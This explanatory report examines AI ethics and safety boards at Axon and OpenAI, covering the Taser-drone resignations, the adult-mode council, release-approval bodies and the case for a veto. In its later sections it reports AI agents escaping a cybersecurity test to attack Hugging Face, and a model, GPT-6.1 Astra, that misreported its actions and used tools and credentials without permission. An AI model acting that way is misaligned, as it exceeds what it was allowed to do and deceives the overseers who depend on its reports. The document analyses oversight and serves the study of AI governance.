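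Axon accepted the advice, but its chief executive, Rick Smith, promised only that the company would not sell facial recognition "at this time", as Tech.co's *Police Body Cam Manufacturer Rejects Facial Recognition Software* reported.

Axon's ethics board may have had less influence on the company's decision to ban face recognition on its body cameras than it appears. Smith, the chief executive, had already told investors in August 2018 that the technology was too inaccurate for police to rely on, according to Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras*. When Axon announced its decision, California's legislature was considering a ban on face recognition in body cameras and Massachusetts was considering a halt to government use, according to ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon’s Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body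 Cameras*. Axon therefore had technical and commercial reasons to wait. The board's contribution may have been to turn Smith's doubts into a public commitment, which is harder to drop quietly.

Members of the board believed they had changed other decisions too. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media and to support laws on licence plate readers. The members acknowledged that Axon sometimes rejected their advice.

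### The Taser drone and the resignations

Axon told its ethics board in about 2021 that it was considering a Taser-armed drone, which police could use when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board considered the proposal for more than a year, and in spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a limited trial. Because its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need. They had begun to write a public report.

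A gunman then killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Less than ten days later, on 2 June, Smith announced that Axon was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The company would install them in schools and other public places, along with cameras that could stream live video. The board had never considered this use, and it had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, the board's chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without first consulting the board, which its operating principles required him to do.

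Axon was required to consult its ethics board, but nobody could enforce the requirement, and members could respond only by objecting or leaving. Nine members resigned on 6 June 2022. The Markup puts the board's size at 12, while the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) puts it at 13. Axon paused the drone programme.

The resignations probably contributed to the pause. Neither the board's vote nor its private pleas had stopped Smith, but the company changed course within days of the dispute becoming public. The members were giving up something valuable, which made their objection more convincing than criticism from people with nothing to lose. But the plan to put armed drones in schools had also alarmed many people outside the board, and Axon might have paused it without the resignations.

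The pause did not end the project. In April 2023 Axon still described armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground vehicles for security forces. By September it had sold no Taser drones. A spokesperson said the work was at an early stage and that interest was highest where drones could save the lives of officers and the public. The company had at least slowed down, although technical difficulties could also explain some of the delay.

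The former members kept pressing Axon from outside. In January 2023 they published a report calling for accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a rule that only a human could decide to use force. A foundation that owned shares in Axon proposed that the company stop developing the drones, citing its failure to consult the board. Both steps made the dispute more public, but neither let the former members see the company's next plans.

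By leaving, the members of Axon's ethics board lost the chance to hear about products while the company was still considering them and to warn the public and legislators early. In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is led by an Axon executive vice president and reviews "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there.

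The nine board members who resigned might not have kept much influence by staying, because Axon had just ignored both the board's advice and its right to be consulted. If they had all stayed, Axon could also have kept citing their names. A threat to resign is probably most useful before a company announces its plans, when it can still change them without embarrassment. The members pleaded with Axon to pull back before it announced the school plan, but resigned only afterwards.

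### Face recognition returns

In December 2025 Axon began a trial of face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a month-long test with up to 50 officers. The software compared faces with police photographs of people who had safety warnings or were wanted for serious crimes. Officers on patrol received no alerts, and trained staff checked possible matches afterwards.

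Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argued that facial recognition had become much more accurate since 2019. Future uses might include finding missing people and recognising dangerous fugitives, two of the three uses that the old board had examined and found problematic. The board had called the technology unreliable, so better accuracy could be a legitimate reason to reconsider those uses. Independent reviewers should judge whether the improvement was large enough.

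Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from its new council but did not say what the council had recommended. In an Associated Press story carried by Sentinel Colorado, Friedman said the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert scrutiny. As chair of the old board, he could have raised these concerns before the trial began, which would have made it harder for Axon to present its plan as the result of careful ethical review.

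Other reviewers had limited control over the trial too. Edmonton's police commission had examined the project in September without objecting. Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes reporting that Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's assessment only on the afternoon of the announcement. The commissioner's office warned that it had not approved the trial, while the police argued that they only had to submit the assessment. The trial went ahead, but a fault stopped the matching for a week. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that the police were expected to report on the results before acting further.

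Axon kept face recognition off its cameras for about six years, which is a substantial result if its ethics board caused even part of it. But the company could change its mind once the reasons for waiting seemed weaker, and by then the people who had advised it had left. An organisation that accepts advice "for now" could agree in advance what evidence would reopen the question and who would judge it.

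### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, the council's eight members came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. The council is separate from the committees that review OpenAI's model releases. OpenAI had already said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but that the company would remain accountable for them.

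OpenAI consulted some members of its expert council before formally launching it, while designing parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) credits them with shaping the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. This influence was useful, but OpenAI had already decided to build the controls, and making the messages kinder does not reduce its revenue.

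The council faced a harder test over "adult mode", a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the plan in the same month as the council, with a launch due in December. The company had therefore committed itself publicly within weeks of the council's first formal session.

Council members expressed strong reservations, and in January 2026 OpenAI told them it was going ahead. *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reported from unnamed sources that the members were unanimous and furious. Members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would find ways to use the feature. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense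 bonds with ChatGPT.

OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's "Adult Mode" in early March. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reported a spokesperson as saying that the company wanted to concentrate on work that mattered more to users but still believed in "treating adults like adults". Later that month, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely.

### Why the council cannot take all the credit

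By March, OpenAI had several other reasons to stop:

- **Age checks.** The system for detecting children had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so an error rate of 12% could have let in up to 12 million of them.
- **Training.** Engineers had trouble getting models to write erotica after training them to avoid it. When they used sexual material as training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).
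- **Investors.** Some saw little profit in the feature and a serious risk to the company's reputation. A scandal over sexual images made by Grok, a rival chatbot, had added to their worries.
- **Staff.** Employees questioned whether the feature suited the company's mission, and one senior employee left over it, Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reported.
- **Priorities.** OpenAI wanted to focus on productivity tools, and it announced the closure of its video app, Sora, in the same week.

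The timing is also evidence against a large role for the council. OpenAI heard its unanimous objection in January but carried on planning a launch in March, so the advice alone was not enough to stop the company. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) attributes the halt to investors and internal teams and does not mention the council. The Next Web lists advisers among the causes but suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

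Some evidence suggests that the council may have influenced OpenAI. The company said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding, and emotional dependence was one of the council's two main concerns. But OpenAI's own staff had identified the same danger, along with compulsive use, in internal documents, so the explanation could have come from the council, the staff or both.

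The council's objection may also have had more effect once it became public. The Journal published its story after the first delay in March and before the indefinite halt, when OpenAI still intended to launch the feature eventually. Investors and employees could then cite a unanimous warning from experts the company had chosen itself, and any later harm would have been much harder to defend in court. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits over deaths allegedly linked to ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that the story changed the decision, but publicity is a plausible way for advice that failed in January to have mattered in March.

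If so, the council owed part of its influence to whoever spoke to the Journal. Leaks are an unreliable substitute for a right to publish, and they can make a company less willing to show its plans to advisers.

The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI's page about the council now lists six members, down from eight, without Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) shows that by August Johansen was the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. Johansen may now have more say over products than the council did, but as an employee rather than an independent critic.

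### Cover or restraint

Critics call some corporate ethics work "ethics-washing", meaning that a company sets up boards and publishes principles to look responsible without changing what it does. Ahlawat and colleagues connect this charge to research on privacy law, which found that vague rules let companies decide what compliance means. Regulators and judges may then accept the existence of a review process as evidence of compliance, so a board can protect the company even if nobody follows its advice.

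Axon's use of its current council gives this reading some support. The standard paragraph at the end of an Axon press release about police records software calls the council "independent" and credits it with guiding the design of the company's products, although an Axon executive led the council, at least in 2023.

The argument that boards really restrain companies rests on decisions that went against the companies' commercial interests. Microsoft reportedly gave up sales, and Axon withdrew its social media tool and kept face recognition off its cameras for years. Companies also take a risk by appointing outsiders with reputations of their own. When members of Axon's board resigned, the company was worse off than if it had never had a board, because its former advisers were now its best-informed critics.

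A board's influence can change over time. Axon's board seems to have had some influence for about four years, until the company's chief executive wanted something badly enough to bypass it. A company's motives for creating a board are therefore a poor guide to what the board does, and individual decisions would be better evidence.

| Evidence | Suggests cover | Suggests restraint |
|---|---|---|
| When the board first saw the plan | After a public announcement | While the company could still drop it cheaply |
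| Advice the company followed | Changes that cost little | A lost sale or late launch, with no legal or technical reason for it |
| Internal papers | Only press releases mention the board | A decision memo changes course and cites the board's reasons |
| Treatment of critics | The company replaces them and keeps their advice private | The company reappoints them and publishes its replies |

Judging by the timing, OpenAI's council looks like cover for adult mode, because Altman announced the feature so soon after the council began its work. Axon's timing was better for the first version of its drone, which its board saw more than a year before the announcement, but much worse for the version for schools.

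Internal documents would be the best evidence, but companies rarely release them. For adult mode, the plan that OpenAI showed the council in January and the memo that recommended the halt in March would answer much of the question. The council probably deserves some credit if the memo relied on its arguments about emotional dependence. If the memo discussed only investors, age checks and the cost of training, the council was probably right about the danger but had little influence on the decision.

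## Safety bodies and release decisions at AI developers

OpenAI has one safety body that can only advise and another that can stop a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, advises on whether a new AI model is safe enough to release, and the chief executive decides. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt the release. Its chair has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay. But when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, it did not say which body had been decisive, and the public record still does not show it.

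### Who advises and who decides

The table shows who at three large developers judges whether a model is safe enough to release. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind entries come from the companies' 2025 frameworks. Anthropic has since revised its policy, so some details may have changed.

| Body | Members | Trigger | Power | Who can overrule it | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
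| Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Company leaders, appointed for a year by the chief executive or a delegate | Each release the framework covers | Recommends | The chief executive or a delegate | Test results and reasons for the release, but not necessarily the group's advice |
| Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI) | Directors of the nonprofit | Major releases and other safety matters | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Nobody in management, though the nonprofit could change its powers | No regular account of its decisions |
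| Responsible scaling officer (Anthropic) | One senior employee | A model that may need stronger safeguards | Decides with the chief executive | The board of directors | Summaries of tests and safeguards |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Board appointments | Chooses directors, but does not decide on releases | A large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers | Trustees' names |
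| Safety councils (Google DeepMind) | Senior staff | A model that reaches a set warning level | Approve the plan for dealing with the risk | Not specified | Test summaries in reports on each model |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines two levels of capability for each. A model with "High" capability would make an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems, and needs strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability would create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

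A release that the framework covers goes through four steps:

1. Staff report on what the model can do and, if it reaches one of these levels, on how well the safeguards work.
2. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes.
3. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
4. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

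The advisory group has little independence from the people it advises. They appoint its members, decide whether to reappoint them and choose the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. They can also act without the group's advice, so under the framework it cannot "filibuster" a decision by delaying. However, the group approves the company's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, which determine what staff test for. Employees can also ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so a chief executive who overrules the group may have to defend the decision to staff.

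It is less clear that the group sees every important decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review at each stage of a model's development, but says only that the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the group. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, also gives the group a weaker role. Under it, OpenAI records why a model's risks are acceptable, drawing on the group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". The document refers readers to the older framework for details of how releases are governed, but this reference may not bind OpenAI to follow the older framework.

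The group also depends on the staff who prepare its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists. If the report is right, the group may now get its evidence from people who work more closely with the teams building the models.

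Anthropic's responsible scaling officer has more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group. Under the 2025 policy, the officer and the chief executive together decide whether safeguards are good enough, and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. But the officer is an employee, and may have to delay a launch that colleagues have worked on for months. The trust is more independent but less involved in release decisions. It can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, who can replace the chief executive. It cannot block the release of a particular model, so its influence on any one release depends on what those directors know and are willing to do.

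Google DeepMind's councils work most like ordinary management approval. Their members include executives who have other responsibilities for the company's models, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the councils are advising or deciding. *How to design an AI ethics board* credits a different DeepMind committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. This is evidence that an internal committee can influence releases at DeepMind, though AlphaFold was a research tool and not the company's main commercial product.

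### How OpenAI's committee gained a veto

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations. Sam Altman, the chief executive it was supposed to advise, led the committee, and its members included the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman (Roth, *OpenAI has a new safety team*). That September, after a 90-day review of the company's safety practices, the committee recommended that it become an independent committee of the board. Peters reported that it would be able to delay launches over safety concerns. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

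In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not opposing the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps OpenAI's safety and security committee in the nonprofit and gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in those areas. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

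The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and must receive the information the board gets. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, so executives who dislike a decision cannot take that authority away without the attorney general knowing.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, said in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role". Robert Weissman, a consumer advocate, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who opposed the restructuring, welcomed the power to halt releases but pointed out in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*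 that the two boards were identical except for Kolter. Directors who might have to stop a launch on one board had often already discussed it on the other.

Kolter gave some evidence on Weissman's point in 2026, when he testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that in many other cases its requests for more information before its final review had also held up releases. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging.

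These delays are good evidence of influence, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and he did not disclose which models it delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. A delay could mean anything from a two-day wait for a missing test to three months of new safety work.

### A part-time committee and problems before release

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. The members may therefore depend on the company's staff for nearly everything they know about a model. The campaign also noted that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. This gives outsiders a reason to want more directors who have no such ties, though it doesn't show that Vélez or Vince would put sales before safety.

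OpenAI's agreement with Delaware gave it a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked there from 2017 to 2021. He joined the nonprofit's board and the committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. His appointment seems to meet Delaware's requirement.

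In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee gained a member who can question technical evidence himself, which matters when management supplies most of it. But one expert cannot follow every training run, and his appointment is weak evidence of how the other members will vote.

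Many serious decisions also come before anyone proposes a release. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". It also reports that agents crashed an internal server on 4 July and that the company resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

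The committee has authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could presumably have intervened. Nobody has said publicly whether it knew about the earlier problems. If it did not know, it had the same problem as San Diego's privacy board.

The incident also exposed a gap in the framework. OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model with Critical capability until it had specified suitable safeguards. It paused work on GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026 because the model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it said it would revise the framework, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the model's Critical rating, the first such rating.

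Not For Private Gain argued that the company was improvising its safeguards, because it had not updated the framework since April 2025. The pause shows that the rating had consequences. But without a written standard, the advisory group would have had to decide what counted as adequate while judging the safeguards, with a launch pending.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety tests, but did not name the tests. The model did not always describe its actions accurately. It also used outside tools and services without asking permission, according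 to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

The model was better in that it gave up less easily on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within a task's limits. An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle is more useful to a programmer, but it may also use a password without permission to get past that obstacle. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

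In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont reports that unnamed researchers at the company had raised the concerns. Jain explained the decision publicly but may not have made it. Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made the final decision, perhaps after a recommendation from the advisory group. The committee could have required the delay, or asked questions that made it unavoidable. Jain's own team could also have stopped the model before any formal review. In its November account, OpenAI says it held the model back to meet its safety standards but does not say who made the decision.

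Outside pressure makes the decision harder to interpret:

- The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, and before OpenAI's own conference for software developers.
- OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions.
- Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported.
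- Anthropic released a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day.

The first three gave OpenAI reasons to look careful, while the fourth was a reason to launch. The company gave up a planned release while a competitor was launching its own, which is fairly good evidence that safety testing affected the decision. It is much weaker evidence that any particular body influenced it, because safety staff could have persuaded undecided executives, or executives who already wanted a delay could have welcomed the test results.

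OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train it further to reward better behaviour. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The effect was therefore a delay of some weeks and more training. The value of that effect depends on how much the training improved the model's honesty and respect for limits.

The company may already have the documents that would show who was responsible. The framework requires it to record the reports the advisory group receives, and the group's decision and reasons. If the group reviewed GPT-6.1 Astra, there should be a dated recommendation to compare with the earlier release plan.

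On the day it announced the delay, OpenAI also proposed an earlier checkpoint. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI describes a full "safety case", an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as a long-term goal. The proposal would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, whereas Columbia's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger. Someone would still need the authority to reject a poor safety case.

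### A resignation and three dismissals

Soon after the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and said publicly that its safety culture was broken. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. His essay for The Atlantic described a company that fixes problems after they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one mistake could not cause a disaster.

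Robinson also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. If so, the advisory group may have had plenty of expertise in AI but very little in running a dangerous operation. In passages quoted on the blog thezvi, he argued that the problem lay deeper than specific rules or laws, and that nobody yet knew how to ensure that more capable models would behave safely when unobserved.

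Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed with the core of the criticism and said that practices that were good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another employee defended the company's habit of releasing models and learning from their use, arguing that this was how people had discovered the dangers. Robinson's complaint was that the company relied too much on catching faults late, so holding back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests caught a fault before launch does not refute him.

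On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out. The researchers rejected this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of his job.

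The published accounts are not enough to decide who was right. A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information even from people who want to make its models safer. But the three also wrote that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That could weaken a safety body whoever was right about the rules, because an engineer who is unsure whether a warning counts as a leak may not send it. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell outside evaluators and confirming that anyone may take a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee.

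### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Tom's Hardware described the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, as a promise to "self-police". According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

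The announced terms give the new teams and the auditors no power over releases. A company could meet the December deadline with a team that only writes reports, and OpenAI could probably meet it with staff it already has. The January standards could still require approval before a launch, for example from the head of the safety team. Since the commitments are voluntary, a company that ignored them would mainly risk bad publicity and the government's displeasure.

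The companies must also hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until the standards are ready, auditors can check a company mainly against its own rules. This could still be useful at OpenAI, where an auditor could list every model and major update released in a year, count how many went to the advisory group, and record what the group recommended. GAO did something similar when it found US agencies that had made purchases without involving their chief information officers.

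### Choices in designing a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* divides the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. A company can make each choice separately, but a weakness in one can undermine the others. For example, OpenAI's committee has strong powers but perhaps no staff of its own.

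The study lists six possible responsibilities for an ethics board: advising the company's directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how the company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles, and receiving reports from whistleblowers. These jobs need different people. Reviewing risk management takes a lot of time and expertise that most ethics board members lack, so a part-time board may do it badly. Whistleblowers need somebody discreet who knows how to protect an employee, and according to the study, a clumsy attempt to help could easily make things worse.

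Advising directors looks like an especially useful role for a body without formal power. Directors usually work part-time and get their information from management, so an independent body inside the company can tell them what management has left out. The study recommends a direct channel, ideally to a board committee that deals with risk, but this will achieve little if the directors care mainly about profit or prestige.

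A board that oversees releases is close to the most important decision. It can set a general policy, such as releasing a smaller version of a model first, or examine each launch. It can also check the company's own risk assessment or commission an outside one. As at NASA, an extra check may make other teams less careful. According to the study, this is a particular problem when the board has time only for a quick look.

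### The case for a veto

The simplest argument for a veto is that executives sometimes override good advice, as they did at Axon over its armed drone and, at first, at OpenAI over adult mode. AI developers are tempted to do the same whenever a competitor is about to launch. A body with binding power can block a release without persuading the executive who will be blamed for the delay.

A veto can also affect product teams before anyone uses it, much as compulsory launch reviews made them consider possible harms in advance. Kolter's account fits this, since many of the delays he described came from requests for information rather than formal demands. A purely advisory body can ask the same questions, but a busy team has less reason to answer them before launch.

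The people who would suffer from a serious accident also have no vote in the company. A chief executive weighs the harm to them against revenue, market share and the company's survival. When the possible harm is very large, it is reasonable to correct for this by giving the final decision to people who are allowed to consider only safety.

### The case against a veto

A company has more reason to keep a decision away from a body that can block it than from one that can only advise. It could call a new model a minor update, limit it to selected customers or use it only inside the company. Government departments had the same incentive to split purchases so that each fell below a spending threshold. OpenAI's safety committee has a right of approval over "safety and security" matters, but the company has not said publicly what those include, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reads the phrase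 narrowly.

Executives may also choose people who are less likely to cause trouble. A chief executive can safely put a fierce critic on an advisory board, because the critic can only complain. If the same seat came with the power to delay a product worth billions, the chief executive might prefer somebody loyal. Christiano's appointment is a counterexample, since he criticised the industry as he joined a committee that can halt releases. But OpenAI appointed him weeks after a serious incident, with a deadline approaching for another independent director, so companies under less pressure might choose differently.

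The third drawback is less candour. An engineer with a vague worry may mention it to an adviser but hesitate to tell a committee that could cancel the launch. Product teams may also send carefully edited reports instead of rough results. The models of delegation suggest that people share information more freely when they expect to benefit from the other side knowing more. The committee would then have less of the evidence it needs to use its added power well.

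A safety body held responsible only for accidents may also block too many releases, because the harm from a bad release is more visible than the benefits lost to a delay. Few people will know, for example, that a delayed model would have helped doctors or found dangerous software flaws.

All of these drawbacks are plausible, but no study has measured them at AI developers. OpenAI's committee gained its power to delay launches in September 2024, so a first test could compare the company's records from before and after that date. If referrals became less frequent or reports less detailed, the case against a veto would be stronger. The comparison would have to allow for the company's growing number of releases.

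A veto seems justified despite its drawbacks for decisions that a company cannot reverse, such as publishing the full model for anyone to download, and for models that could cause disaster during testing. It needs a clear rule for which decisions go to the safety body, and somebody other than the product team should apply that rule. For an ordinary update that the company can withdraw within hours, good advice and close monitoring may be enough.

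### Options between advice and a veto

A duty to respond would be the easiest addition. OpenAI's chief executive would have to give written reasons for rejecting the advisory group's recommendation, and the company would publish a summary with the model's safety report. That record would make a bad decision harder to defend after an accident. The company could leave staff names out of the published summary so that people can still speak candidly.

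A timed delay would let an advisory group stop a release for a short, fixed period. Suppose that a company plans to launch a model on 6 October, and that its advisory group objects on 1 October and imposes a 14-day hold. The directors then have until 15 October to extend the hold, require changes or let the launch go ahead. If they do nothing, the hold ends and the company can launch nine days late. The hold stops executives from launching before the directors have had time to consider the objection, but it does not let the group block a product indefinitely. The rule should allow only one hold per release unless new evidence appears, because a group that could repeat holds would in effect have a veto.

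Direct access to directors matters most where the directors can already act, as they can at OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee may demand reports from management, but first it has to know there is something to ask about. The advisory group could send every recommendation, along with any dissent among its members, to the committee and the chief executive at the same time. It should report serious problems during training and testing in the same way, before anyone has proposed a release.
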